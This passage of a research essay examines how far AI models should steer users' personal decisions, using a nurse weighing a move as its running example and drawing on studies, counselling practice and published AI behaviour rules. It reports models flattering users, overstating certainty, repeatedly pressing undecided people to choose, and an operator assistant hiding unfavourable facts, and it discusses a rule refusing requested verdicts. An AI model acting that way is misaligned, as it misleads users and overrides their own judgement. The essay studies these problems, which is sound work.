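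In most of these conversations, users asked Claude for verdicts and scripts rather than having its views pushed on them. They got what they asked for and rarely objected. Reality distortion potential came most often from flattering agreement with what the user already believed, followed by unjustified precision about things nobody could know. The potential to distort value judgements came most often from pronouncements on other people's character, such as calling a partner "toxic" or "narcissistic". The potential to distort actions came most often from complete scripts, often romantic messages, sometimes with instructions on how many hours to wait before sending them. An assistant could cause all of this without advising more forcefully than the user had asked it to.

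### Potential harm and actual harm

These rates measure disempowerment potential, meaning the risk of harm rather than harm itself. Sharma and colleagues compare it to a patient's position with a doctor, who controls the prescriptions and much of what the patient understands about the illness. The doctor could use that power to mislead the patient, but a good doctor uses it for the patient's benefit. Similarly, a nurse who lets the assistant decide what a child owes a parent makes it possible for someone else's values to replace the nurse's own, even if the answer happens to match them. Sharma and colleagues state that deference is not in itself disempowering, which is consistent with cases where deferring to an adviser is reasonable.

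To look for actual harm, the researchers searched the conversations with moderate or severe potential for signs that the user had acted on a false belief or regretted following the assistant. They found signs of actual reality distortion in 0.048% of all conversations (about 1 in 2,100) and of actual action distortion in 0.018% (about 1 in 5,600). They found no actual value judgement distortion.

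In the cases of action distortion, people had typically sent a partner, former partner or relative a message that Claude had drafted or coached them to write. Some regretted it immediately, saying things like "it wasn't me" and "I should have listened to my own intuition". Several of these messages led to rejection or made a conflict worse. People who had adopted false beliefs mostly kept believing them, even after ending relationships or confronting supposed conspirators.

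Sharma and colleagues think these figures are probably too low, because most people who regret a decision don't return to the same conversation to say so. A nurse who resigned on Claude's advice and regretted it a year later would not appear in the data. The absence of value judgement distortion from the data is especially weak evidence that it doesn't happen, since a person whose values have shifted may never notice.

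The figures could also be too high. About 13,000 conversations had moderate or severe action distortion potential, and the model flagged signs of actual harm in roughly 270 of them. If it wrongly flagged one in a hundred of the 13,000, about half of the 270 would be mistakes. Regret is also an imperfect sign of distortion, because someone can send a message that fully expresses their values and still regret it when the reply is unkind.

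### Why training may not correct the problem

Claude users can rate a conversation with a thumbs up or a thumbs down. In a separate sample of over 500,000 rated conversations, Sharma and colleagues found that conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential got a higher share of thumbs up than average. This was true of all three kinds of distortion and was similar across subjects. Such conversations also became more common in the sample between late 2024 and late 2025, which might reflect changes in Claude, in its users, or only in which users leave ratings.

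The approval is understandable, because people who ask for a verdict or a script are usually pleased to get one, and many of them may have benefited. The ratings apply to whole conversations, and nobody knows how the same people would have rated a reply that left the verdict to them. But training a model to earn more of these high ratings would risk rewarding the conversations in which users hand over the most judgement.

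Developers often train assistants with a preference model, a second model that predicts which of several replies people would prefer. Sharma and colleagues tested one that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. They wrote 360 prompts designed to invite disempowering answers, generated 32 replies to each, and had the preference model pick the best from larger and larger sets. The share of disempowering replies among its picks changed little as the sets grew, which suggests that the model neither penalised nor rewarded them much.

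So the preference model was less biased towards such replies than the users' ratings might suggest, but training against it would not reliably remove them. The prompts were artificial, and the model that judged the replies was inconsistent. When two replies gave the same advice, it sometimes passed one and failed the other because only the first added something like "but you know best". A developer who relied on that judge could end up with an assistant that gave just as many verdicts but added a disclaimer to each.

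Cheng and colleagues showed 198 people pairs of replies to the same personal question, where one reply gave a verdict and the other left the judgement to the user. People asked which reply they preferred mildly favoured the verdict, choosing it 54% of the time, while those asked which would better help them develop their own interpretation chose it 47% of the time. The question a developer asks its raters can therefore change which reply looks better, though the difference here was only seven percentage points.

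Asking users for ratings later might help more. In the rated Claude conversations, approval fell below average when there were signs that the user had acted against their own values or adopted a value judgement that wasn't theirs. But it stayed above average when users had come to believe something false and acted on it. A developer that waited a month before asking for a rating might learn about a message the user regretted sending, but would still get a positive rating from someone who had broken with their family over a nonexistent conspiracy.

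## Helping users think for themselves

Users tend to approve of replies that decide for them, so a developer who wants an assistant to leave more of the thinking to users may have to accept lower ratings. Researchers have tried several ways to get users to think for themselves. They tested most of these on tasks with right answers, where it is easy to see whether people thought better, and only a few on personal decisions like the nurse's.

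### Thinking before the answer arrives

Doctors sometimes use checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" to avoid settling on the first diagnosis that comes to mind. Designers call this kind of interruption a cognitive forcing function. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three of these functions in an experiment with 199 people. Participants looked at pictures of meals and chose which ingredient to replace to cut the carbohydrates. A simulated AI suggested a replacement and identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some people saw the suggestion and its explanation at once. Others had to wait 30 seconds, click a button to see the suggestion, or make their own choice before seeing it, which they could then revise.

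When the AI picked the wrong ingredient, people who saw its suggestion at once followed it 64% of the time, compared with 48% under the forcing designs. The three designs worked about equally well, but none fully protected people from bad advice. When the AI was wrong, people chose the right ingredient 8% of the time without forcing, 27% with forcing, and 49% with no AI at all.

Across all the questions, forcing hardly changed how often people found the right ingredient (57% versus 56%). Since a quarter of the AI's suggestions were wrong, these figures imply that forcing lowered people's accuracy by roughly 5 points when the AI was right. It seems to have made them warier of good advice as well as bad. Forcing is therefore worth using mainly when the advice is often wrong, or when following bad advice does more harm than missing good advice. People also found the forcing designs more complex.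 Those who enjoy effortful thinking tended to benefit more from them.

A later experiment suggests that what people are asked to think about matters. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, had 214 people review an AI's plan for a piece of writing. Asking them to identify the plan's hidden assumptions reduced overreliance the most, without adding to their mental load. But people thought it was more helpful to be asked what would happen if one step changed. Using both prompts may have been worse than using one.

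In a conversation, the simplest way for an assistant to have users choose first is to ask, "Which way are you leaning, and why?" People with no view of their own seem to adopt almost any answer, judging by the film quiz and the trolley experiment. A nurse who has answered that question can also see later whether the assistant's reply changed which way they were leaning.

This has two drawbacks. People who have already made an estimate tend to discount better ones, so the nurse may benefit from seeing hiring times before guessing them. And if the nurse tells the assistant which way they are leaning, it is likely to agree. The nurse could avoid this by writing the leaning down without sending it.

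In *AI, Help Me Think—but for Myself*, Reicherts and Zhang (2025) built an AI that responded to people's own reasoning about an investment decision. It fitted better with how people were thinking than an AI that simply made recommendations, and it led to slightly better outcomes. But it took more effort to use and gave people fewer new ideas, which could be a serious loss for, for example, a nurse who had never thought of asking for a career break.

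### Questions instead of conclusions

A reader can skim an explanation without following it, but answering a question takes some thought. *Thinking Is Not Writing* (2026) describes an experiment by Danry and colleagues in which people spotted logically flawed statements more accurately when an AI gave feedback as questions than as explanations.

In *Thinking Assistants*, Park, Subramonyam and Kulkarni (2023) asked 80 people whether professional success or work-life balance would matter more to them over the next five years. One group wrote about it in a blank text box. The others talked to a chatbot that only asked questions, only gave advice, or combined questions with information. Raters who did not know which group each person was in then counted the reasons and strategies people discussed.

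The combination produced more reasoning than any of the other three. Some people whose chatbot only asked questions found them hard to answer, or felt that they "weren't really going anywhere". In the advice group, 8 of 20 complained that the messages were too long or had too much information.

More reasons do not necessarily make a better decision, and the four groups gave similar ratings of how deeply they had thought. The comparison with writing alone was also uneven, because chatbot users had to exchange at least ten messages while the writers could stop after five minutes and 30 words.

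In a longer, less encouraging trial, Soh and colleagues randomly assigned young adults to a four-day career reflection programme, either in conversation with GPT-4o or through a written survey with nearly the same questions. In the larger of their two samples, the people who talked to GPT-4o ended slightly less committed to their career plans and slightly more doubtful. They were also more flexible, and a month later they were exploring a wider range of careers. The survey cost almost nothing and drew as much writing from people as the chatbot did, about 1,400 words each.

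To find out why, Nepal, Soh and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked*, analysed all 17,930 messages from the conversations. In the larger sample, GPT-4o was told not to validate everything automatically and to ask gently challenging questions, but it validated people in 52% of its messages and challenged them in 1%. Validation had no detectable link to how people fared, but repeated demands for a decision did. When someone hesitated between two plans, or said they wanted to combine them, GPT-4o often asked them to choose again. People who received the most demands ended up with the most doubt about their careers.

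The doubt may have caused some of the demands, since people who hesitated gave GPT-4o more occasions to ask. More doubt is not always bad either, because some of the plans may have warranted it. Still, an assistant would lose little by following Nepal and colleagues' advice to limit such demands and to accept it when someone declines to decide. If the nurse says "I don't know yet", rephrasing the question is unlikely to help.

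When an assistant asks questions before answering, it can also make people less careful with the answer. Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Is That Clear?*, had 180 people use an assistant for everyday choices, such as finding a smart lock that could be installed within a week. For half of them, the assistant first asked two questions about their preferences. Each person received three answers, one that met all the stated requirements and two that each broke one.

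| | No questions first | Two questions first |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted a correct answer unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Accepted a faulty answer unchanged | 39% | 52% |
| Average time reading the answer | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |

Some of the extra acceptance was reasonable, because the answers that followed questions fitted people's preferences better. But people were more likely to accept a faulty answer if the fault was in a part the assistant had asked about (60%) than if it was elsewhere (43%). They may have assumed that the assistant had dealt with whatever it asked about, although the fault could also have been harder to notice because those parts were tailored to them. For example, a nurse who says "days" when the assistant asks which shifts they want might not check that the vacancies it lists are for day posts.

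### Looking at the decision from outside

An assistant can also make the case for the option the user is about to reject. In *Considering the Opposite*, Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984) gave mixed evidence about the death penalty to students with strong views on it. Telling the students to be fair and unbiased did little to reduce their bias, but it fell when they had to ask themselves whether they would have judged each study the same way if it had supported the other side.

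Groups sometimes appoint a devil's advocate to argue against the prevailing view. According to *Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration* (2026), people in this role often argue weakly for things they do not believe, but a language model in the role improved groups' decisions in risk-prediction tasks under the right conditions. These tasks had checkable answers, so the result may not apply to the nurse's decision.

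This differs from routine contradiction because the nurse knows why the assistant is making the argument. When it says "You're leaning towards going, so here is the best case for staying", it isn't presenting that case as its own opinion. The case can still mislead, because a language model can argue equally fluently for two options when one is far worse. The assistant should therefore also say how strong it thinks the case is.

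The assistant can also ask what the nurse would tell a friend. In *Exploring Solomon's Paradox*, Grossmann and Kross (2014) asked people to imagine that either their own partner or a friend's had been unfaithful. People reasoned more wisely about the friend's problem, in that they were more willing to admit the limits of what they knew, consider other points of view and look for a compromise. The difference disappeared when people thought about their own problem from an outsider's perspective. Older people were no wiser than younger ones about their own problems.

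The question "What would you tell a colleague in your position?" is short and doesn't add the assistant's own opinion. But Grossmann and Kross scored how people reasoned about an imaginary betrayal, and did not follow real relationships to see how they turned out. Imagining a colleague in the same position might ease the nurse's guilt after a bad phone call, but it could also lead the nurse to overlook their attachment to the parent, which is one of the reasons for moving.

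### Training an assistant to give fewer verdicts

Cheng and colleagues tried to change the assistant instead of the user. They called a reply "oracular" if it supplied what an oracle-style request asks for. If someone asks "Should I do a PhD?", recommending one is oracular, while only giving facts about PhD programmes is not.

Their first method was to add a description of the user's goal to each question. The user wanted either to figure the matter out themselves, to get a quick, direct answer, or to build lasting understanding. Like any other instruction, this leaves the model itself unchanged. In all seven models the researchers tested, saying that the user wanted to figure the matter out themselves reduced oracular replies, while asking for a quick answer increased them.

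They also let each model decide which of the three goals the user had before replying. The three commercial models decided that the user wanted a quick answer 47% to 58% of the time, compared with 0% to 8% for four small open models. Simply asking models to reason about users' long-term goals had no significant effect. So the commercial models could answer less like oracles, but they often assumed that users wanted speed. Anderson and colleagues would have users choose the assistant's role: a concierge that does what they ask, a collaborator that thinks with them, or a coach that challenges them. The assistant would then not have to guess, although people who misjudge how they use AI might choose badly.

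Cheng and colleagues' second method, direct preference optimisation, changes the model. They took 6,821 messages that had originally received oracular replies and had Gemini 2.5 Pro write a less oracular reply to each. They then trained the small open models on these pairs. For each pair, the training compares how far the model has moved towards one reply and away from the other:

margin = log(new probability of reflective reply / old probability) − log(new probability of oracular reply / old probability)

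Suppose the reflective reply becomes twice as likely as before and the oracular one half as likely. The margin is then log 2 − log ½, or log 4. Training adjusts the model's weights to increase the margin. After training on thousands of pairs, the model also gives fewer oracular replies to questions outside the training data, without any extra instruction. Training reduced oracular replies about as much as describing the user's goal did.

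With both methods, the models that became least oracular also got the lowest scores from a reward model, a type of preference model. The retrained models asked more clarifying questions, which score poorly because they are less immediately helpful. Cheng and colleagues see this as a reason to doubt the scoring. They may be right, but some of the replies may also have been worse.

People's own choices do not settle the matter. In Cheng and colleagues' preference test, these retrained models wrote the replies that left the judgement to the user. People chose those replies 46% of the time on immediate preference and 53.1% of the time when thinking of their own interpretation, and the second figure is not distinguishable from chance. People did not clearly favour the reflective replies even for the purpose they were meant to serve. But the replies came from small models and answered other people's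 questions. A stronger model answering the nurse's own question might do better, or might only make its verdict more tempting.

Cheng and colleagues did not test whether less oracular replies change what users do. No study seems to show that any of these methods lastingly improves people's own judgement about personal decisions. The closest evidence comes from *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024), in which the AI explained how its reasoning differed from the answer a person would probably give. This improved people's own decision-making skills more than ordinary explanations did, with no loss of accuracy. The career trial followed people for a month, but it measured their commitment and exploration, not how good their choices were. A better test would be to help people with one decision and then see how they handle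 a different one alone, months later.

### What health professionals learned earlier

Doctors and counsellors had to help people make their own decisions long before AI assistants did. A patient decision aid is a leaflet, video or website that describes the options and the chances of each outcome, and helps patients work out what matters to them. The 2024 Cochrane review by Stacey and colleagues covered 209 studies with 107,698 people and 71 decisions. Compared with usual care, decision aids raised patients' knowledge scores by about 12 points out of 100 and nearly doubled the share with an accurate idea of the risks. Patients who used them were also 75% more likely to make an informed choice that matched their values, and 28% less likely to leave the decision to their clinician. The aids had no clear effect on regret.

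This is the best evidence that people can get substantial help with a personal decision without being told what to choose. It fits Park and colleagues' finding that questions work better with information. But doctors often have good statistics on the outcomes of each treatment, while no randomized trial has compared outcomes for nurses who move home and nurses who stay where they are.

Genetic counsellors made non-directiveness a professional ideal, partly to distance themselves from eugenics. They would inform prospective parents and let them choose. In *Is Non-Directive Genetic Counselling Possible?*, Angus Clarke (1991) argued that counsellors could not fully achieve this, because offering a prenatal test implies that it would be sensible to take it and act on the result. Michie and colleagues (1997) studied recorded consultations and found that counsellors often gave advice and expressed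 opinions anyway. Other critics complained that a counsellor who won't answer "What would you do?" may be abandoning people when they most need help.

An assistant has the same difficulty. Raising the idea of a career break makes the nurse more likely to ask for one, even if the assistant calls it "an option" instead of a recommendation. Leaving it out would also affect the decision. The assistant can't avoid influencing the nurse by giving up recommendations, but it can be open about why it mentions one thing and not another.

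The psychologist William Miller developed motivational interviewing in the 1980s for people with drinking problems. The counsellor usually favours a goal, such as less drinking, rather than staying neutral, but tries to get the client to express the reasons for it. The counsellor asks open questions to draw out "change talk" and then reflects it back. As Nepal and colleagues note, research has found that how firmly clients state a commitment in these sessions predicts whether they act on it.

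That makes the method useful for people who want to drink less, and risky for a nurse who does not know whether to move. If the assistant asked only "What would be good about living nearer?", the nurse would supply the arguments for moving and might well be persuaded by them. Miller and Rose (2015) recommend exploring both sides equally when the counsellor wants to stay neutral. They also warn that doing this with undecided people tends to weaken their commitment to change, so even a balanced list of pros and cons has an effect. In either case, it would suit an assistant to follow the motivational interviewing habit of asking permission before giving advice and afterwards asking what the person makes of it.

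### Two replies to the nurse

Suppose the nurse has said that they are leaning towards going, and asks, "Should I go?" An assistant could give a verdict:

"Yes, I would go. Your parent has had two falls since the spring, and I think you'd regret missing these years more than losing your seniority. But I'd ask your hospital for a six-month career break before resigning. Most posts at your grade are night shifts, and a day post will probably take about eight months to find, which is longer than your savings would last."

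Or it could give a reflective answer:

"I'd wait for an offer before resigning, because most of the posts at your grade are night shifts and a day post will probably take about eight months to find, longer than your savings would last. A six-month career break would let you try living there first. Whether to move for good depends on how much three evenings a week with your parent would mean to you, compared with your seniority, your colleagues and about £4,000 a year. Do you know what your parent would want? You're leaning towards going, so I'll also give you the best case for staying, which is that a neighbour already calls every morning and you could visit at weekends without giving up your post. I can tell you which way I lean, if that would help."

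Both replies contain the same forecast and the same firm warning about resigning, which rests mostly on facts. They differ in how they handle the value judgment. In the first, the assistant predicts what the nurse will regret and treats that as settling the matter, though the nurse may never have mentioned regret. In the second, the assistant identifies the comparison the decision depends on and leaves the nurse to make it.

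The second reply isn't neutral either. It makes a case for staying but no matching case for going, which makes sense only because the nurse already leans toward going. Its question may also steer the nurse, since many parents would answer "Don't worry about me" whatever they wanted. But the parent's wishes matter, and the first reply leaves them out. The second reply takes longer to read and gives the nurse more to do, which may be too much at the end of a night shift.

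A reply that said only "This is a very personal choice. What does your heart tell you?" would be worse than either. It wouldn't tell the nurse about the night shifts or offer a way to think about the decision. A developer might still like it, because nobody could blame the assistant for the result. The reflective reply avoids this evasion by giving the nurse the facts, and an opinion if the nurse wants one.

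Questions can also steer without appearing to. "How would you feel if your parent fell again while you were two hundred miles away?" recommends nothing, but it could influence the nurse more than the entire first reply. It is also harder to dispute than "you'd regret missing these years", because it makes no claim. The assistant can check for this by considering whether it would ask an equally pointed question on the other side, such as how the nurse would feel after two years of night shifts among strangers. If the assistant has an opinion, stating it openly is more honest than leading the nurse to it with questions.

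### When a direct answer helps more

Some questions do not call for reflection. If a nurse asks how a career break affects their pension, the assistant should explain the rule. If the nurse's parent has fallen and can't get up, it should tell the nurse to call an ambulance.

A direct answer can also help someone who has already done the thinking. Cheng and colleagues warn that an assistant that will analyse a situation endlessly may encourage people to keep replaying it instead of accepting it or acting. For a nurse who has leaned towards moving for two years, "I'd go, mainly because you've wanted to for so long and the career break makes it reversible" may be more useful than another list of considerations.

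An assistant's verdict on a personal decision can prompt reflection, as a coin toss can, by showing users which answer they had hoped for. But unlike a coin toss, the verdict comes with reasons, which may lead users to dismiss their first reaction. The assistant could reduce that risk by stating its verdict in one sentence and asking whether the user feels relieved or disappointed before giving its reasons.

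## What developers tell their assistants to do

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish long documents on how they want their models to behave. Both include general guidance that applies when a user asks for advice on a personal decision, such as whether to move. Both companies want the assistant to be honest, point out mistakes and leave the decision to the user. They are less clear, and differ more, on whether it should recommend a choice when the user wants one.

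Other developers offer less to compare. Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* is a draft that will not guide models until 2027. *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (Revell, 2026) reports that the draft focuses on keeping humans in control of superintelligence, AI far more capable than people.

### OpenAI's rules

In an August 2025 blog post, *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for*, OpenAI said that ChatGPT shouldn't give an answer when someone asks whether to break up with their boyfriend. It should help the person think the question through by asking questions and weighing pros and cons. OpenAI said it would soon introduce this behaviour for high-stakes personal decisions.

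OpenAI's main rulebook, the Model Spec, is less strict. The company rewrote it in October 2026 around five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand people's intentions and values to handle situations their instructions don't cover. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises facilitating human agency as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

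*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the passage most relevant to the nurse. The passage warns against two opposite mistakes. One is following instructions literally or seeking immediate approval, which may lead the model not to mention something the user has overlooked. The other is privately deciding what the user "really" wants, which replaces the user's judgement with the model's. GPT, as OpenAI now calls the model, should therefore consider how the user might respond to new information or a chance to think more carefully. It can raise these points, but it shouldn't treat its prediction of the user's eventual decision as one the user has already made.

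GPT may volunteer disagreement. Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, reads OpenAI's position as warning people about a foolish choice and then letting them make it. OpenAI's example is a user who might regret sending an angry email. This is an easy case because most people would agree that the email can wait until morning. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples are similarly easy and don't teach the model what to do in hard cases.

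Whether GPT may give a verdict depends partly on which instructions take priority. OpenAI (2025) set out the order in the previous October's version, and Mowshowitz finds it essentially unchanged. Nobody can override a "root" rule. Users can override a "user" default only explicitly, but hints in the conversation are enough to override a "guideline." Objectivity is one of the stronger defaults. According to Newsroom America, users can explicitly ask for a particular perspective, but GPT should not adopt one because it guesses they would like to hear it. For example, GPT should argue for moving if a nurse writes "make the case for moving," but if the nurse only sounds keen to move, it should mention the night shifts just as it would to a reluctant nurse.

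OpenAI wants GPT to be truthful about what it does and doesn't know. The first Model Spec, from May 2024, also ranked the possible results from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. That ranking works for the pension rules, but not for whether to move, which depends on the nurse's values. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), an August 2026 update clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises. This matters if the nurse's question assumes that day posts are easy to find.

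OpenAI's firmest rule on reliance concerns emotional attachment. The October 2025 version of its Model Spec included a root-level section on respecting users' real-world ties, under which the model should not encourage isolation or emotional reliance on itself. But a user could have plenty of friends, feel nothing for ChatGPT and still let it make every decision. The general aim of strengthening people's ability to choose seems more relevant to that kind of reliance, though it is much less specific.

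### Anthropic's constitution

Anthropic's current constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, relies more on judgement than on rules. This contrasts with OpenAI's approach, and Mowshowitz thinks the difference has grown. The constitution has no equivalent of OpenAI's August 2025 rule against answering questions about high-stakes personal decisions.

Anthropic wants Claude to give frank advice that fits the person's situation and comes from care instead of defensive caution. Claude is meant to offer honest opinions, point out when a plan looks mistaken, and then respect the user's decision. It is also meant to express neither more nor less confidence than it has and generally avoid being deliberately vague.

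In the same document, Anthropic asks Claude to protect people's independent thinking, partly because Claude talks to so many people. Claude should offer balanced perspectives where relevant, be wary of promoting its own views, and respect people's right to reach their own conclusions. Anthropic also suggests a check similar to the earlier rough test for manipulation. If Claude is influencing someone in a way it wouldn't be comfortable disclosing, something has probably gone wrong.

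Anthropic asks Claude to consider whether users would, on reflection, endorse relying on it. Someone who asks for code may not want to learn programming, so Claude can simply write it. If someone relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude can provide it while helping them find other sources of support.

### Applying the rules to the nurse

The table gives one reading of what each document implies. None of them discusses the nurse's case, so some cells are inferences.

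| Situation | OpenAI's August 2025 post | OpenAI's October 2026 Model Spec | Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Should I move?" | Ask questions and weigh pros and cons, without an answer | Set out facts and overlooked consequences, whichever way the nurse leans | Give relevant facts and, where useful, an honest opinion |
| "Just tell me, yes or no." | Still no answer | Probably answer, and say what the answer depends on | Probably answer, with no more confidence than is warranted |
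| The nurse plans to resign without an offer | Raise the risk among the cons | Warn the nurse, then leave the choice to them | Warn the nurse frankly, then respect the choice |
| The nurse asks about every small decision for weeks | No specific rule | Help the nurse choose without it | Consider whether the nurse would endorse this reliance |

All three documents allow the assistant to explain that the nurse's savings would run out before a day-shift job is likely to open up. They differ on the second row. A nurse who has thought about moving for two years and wants a second opinion could get one from Claude, and probably from a model following the 2026 Spec, but not from one following the August post.

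This also conflicts with OpenAI's own stated position. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that OpenAI doesn't want models to pursue their own view of what is good for people. Refusing to give a verdict that an adult has clearly asked for looks like an example of that, although here the view is OpenAI's and not the model's. OpenAI could answer that a public rule is at least predictable, whereas nobody can inspect a model's private guess about what a user needs. But the August post isn't part of the Model Spec, so it has no place in the order of authority. If the two conflict, the Spec seems the better guide to what OpenAI now wants, since it is newer and more detailed.

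In *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025), OpenAI already wanted models to help users make their own best decisions without steering them, while also giving critical feedback where appropriate. These aims can conflict, because telling a nurse that a plan to resign is unwise is critical feedback that also steers the nurse's decision.

Anthropic asks Claude to be frank but also wary of promoting its own views, and these aims can conflict. A conditional opinion can often satisfy both. For example, Claude might tell a nurse who is deciding whether to move, "I'd move if evenings with your parent matter more to you than seniority." This doesn't work if the nurse replies, "I know all that. What would you do?" Frankness then favours giving an answer, while encouraging the nurse to think independently may favour asking another question.

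Claude has to guess what the nurse would endorse on reflection, so that test doesn't settle the question. People disagree even after reflecting. In the study by Cheng and colleagues, donors who had seen reports on their own chat histories split almost evenly between thinking they used AI the right amount and thinking they used it too much. Claude usually knows less about the nurse's habits than the donors learned about their own from those reports. It could ask, "Do you want my view, or would you rather work it out with me?", but someone at the end of a night shift may want an answer that they would not choose the next morning.

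OpenAI's rules also contain a less obvious conflict between style and honesty. The 2026 Spec retires most of the detailed style guidance so that GPT can adapt to each person's preferences. But how confident an answer sounds is partly a matter of style, and people trust confident wording more. If the nurse likes short, decisive replies, GPT could drop the range of five to twelve months and say "about eight". Honesty about uncertainty should take priority over that preference.

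OpenAI's rules also let developers who build products on its models ask for a particular perspective. In the 2025 version, OpenAI gives developers broad latitude and trusts that those who restrict users too much will lose customers. Suppose a staffing agency earns a fee for each nurse who relocates, and uses hidden instructions to make its assistant emphasise the benefits of a new city. OpenAI's ban on manipulation should rule out invented deadlines. It is much less clear whether the ban rules out describing forty vacancies without mentioning that most are night shifts, and competition is a weak safeguard because customers can't see the bias.

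### How far models comply

A rulebook is evidence of what a developer wants, and developers admit that their models fall short of it. OpenAI wrote in October 2025 that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Model Spec. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company used the same words about the new version a year later.

The best-known failure came in April 2025, when OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update within days because it had made the model too flattering. *SpecEval* (2025) points out that the Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy. OpenAI linked the problem partly to changes meant to make better use of user feedback, so training on what users liked seems to have outweighed the written rule.

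*SpecEval* also tested compliance more broadly, generating prompts for each of over a hundred statements from developers' published rules and using language models to judge the replies. It tested 16 models from six developers and found compliance gaps of up to 20%. The judges included the developers' own models, so a company can't easily blame a failure on an outsider's reading of its rules. But a judge may miss the same problems as the model it is judging. Testing rules one at a time also reveals little about the nurse's question, which is hard because two rules conflict.

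For Claude, the most relevant evidence is the study of 1.5 million conversations. Anthropic describes the pattern in the riskier ones as Claude "obliging rather than redirecting" users who asked what to do or what to write. Severe cases were rare, but mild potential for each kind of distortion appeared in roughly one in 50 to one in 70 conversations. On the raters' scale, if a user with common symptoms fears a rare disease, a reply scores "none" if it explains that many conditions share those symptoms and suggests seeing a doctor, and "severe" if it confirms the self-diagnosis without caveats.

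Confirming the diagnosis clearly breaks Anthropic's rule on confidence. Giving someone a script or verdict they asked for may not break any rule, because Anthropic also wants Claude to be helpful and respect people's choices. The conversations date from December 2025, the month before Anthropic published the constitution, so they can't show how well later models follow it. Anthropic reports that sycophancy has declined with each generation of models, but says reducing it won't be enough, because users often defer to the model even when it doesn't flatter them.

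The rule on reliance may be the hardest to enforce. Anthropic says its safeguards work mainly on single exchanges and may miss patterns that develop over time. A nurse, for example, could get an excellent answer to every question and still gradually stop deciding anything alone. Claude or Anthropic would have to track the nurse's conversations to notice this, and some users would object to that more than to the reliance.

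OpenAI's emphasis on intent makes it important for models to infer what people want. When Cheng and colleagues left models to infer the user's goal, the three proprietary models inferred that the user wanted a quick answer 47% to 58% of the time. The same three gave fewer verdicts when told that the user wanted to think the matter through.

It is hard to say how often the models were wrong, because nobody asked the people who had written the questions. Few of the donors leaned towards an assistant that tells them what to do, which suggests that the models too often assumed users wanted a quick answer. But someone who generally wants help thinking may still want a quick answer about one text message. A clarifying question would show which kind of help the person wants, but Cheng and colleagues cite research showing that models rarely ask one where a person would. They tend to assume the missing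 details and commit to an answer.

The donation experiment by Maier and colleagues tests OpenAI's objectivity rule more directly. GPT-5.5 mostly affirmed what people were already inclined to do and challenged no one. An objective model could adjust its advice to what each person cared about, but it should also have disagreed with somebody. GPT-5.5 is older than the 2026 Spec, though OpenAI had told its models not to be sycophantic long before then.

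Nobody seems to have tested current models on decisions like the nurse's against each developer's own rules. A developer could write a thousand such cases and submit each twice, once from a user who leans towards moving and once from a user who leans towards staying. The recommendations could reasonably differ, since the leaning is some evidence of what the user values. But both replies should include the night shifts, the eight-month forecast and the warning about savings, and the developer could count how often they do.

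## How much influence is right: the main positions

The rules that OpenAI and Anthropic write for their models mix four positions on how far an assistant should influence a decision: it should only inform, advise frankly, give as much direction as the user chooses, or steer people towards whatever makes their lives go better. People on all sides can agree that the assistant should tell the nurse that most of the vacancies are night shifts, but they disagree about what it should do next.

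### Inform and never recommend

The case for giving only information is that the decision depends partly on the user's values. Whether the nurse should move depends on how much the evenings with the parent are worth, and only the nurse can settle that. An assistant that recommends a choice has to assume an answer, and people readily adopt it. OpenAI came close to this position in August 2025, when it said that ChatGPT shouldn't tell people whether to break up with a boyfriend. Genetic counsellors also long treated non-directiveness as an ideal.

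Two earlier results support this position. In the trolley experiment, a bare recommendation changed people's moral judgements about as much as one with reasons, so a verdict can replace thinking as easily as assist it. Patient decision aids improve people's choices without telling them what to choose, which suggests that an assistant can help without giving a verdict.

An assistant can change what people care about without recommending anything. Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026), in *Deflecting the Value Compass*, tested this with 200 American adults. Each person read three real dilemmas, such as whether to take a better-paid job in another city or stay where one's partner is happy. After writing advice on each dilemma, they rated how important various values were to them. Before advising on the second dilemma, 150 people discussed it with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for up to ten minutes, and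 the other 50 read a fixed AI-written summary of the considerations. The chatbots had instructions to help people reason without recommending an action or promoting any value.

Talking to a chatbot raised people's "personal focus" by 0.31 to 0.43 points on a six-point scale, or roughly 0.4 to 0.5 standard deviations, compared with reading the summary. Personal focus is how much importance people give to values that serve their own interests, such as achievement, relative to values that concern their relations with others. Most of the change came from higher ratings for values like personal success, and people did not report caring much less about others. The difference had almost vanished by the third dilemma, which everyone handled without AI.

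A shift in judgment that fades within the hour could still matter to a nurse who sends a resignation letter during that hour. But the people who talked to a chatbot spent nearly four minutes longer on the dilemma, so the extra thinking may have caused some of the shift. They were also advising strangers and had nothing at stake.

Defenders of giving only information can point out that the comparison group also received information, and its values did not shift in the same way. On this view, the conversation caused the shift, and a well-made leaflet would be safe. The reply is fair, but an assistant that answers follow-up questions, unlike a leaflet, has to choose what to mention next. The experiment shows that withholding a verdict doesn't make an assistant neutral. Because no group received a verdict, it doesn't show whether giving one would have shifted people's values more.

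### Advise frankly, as a knowledgeable friend would

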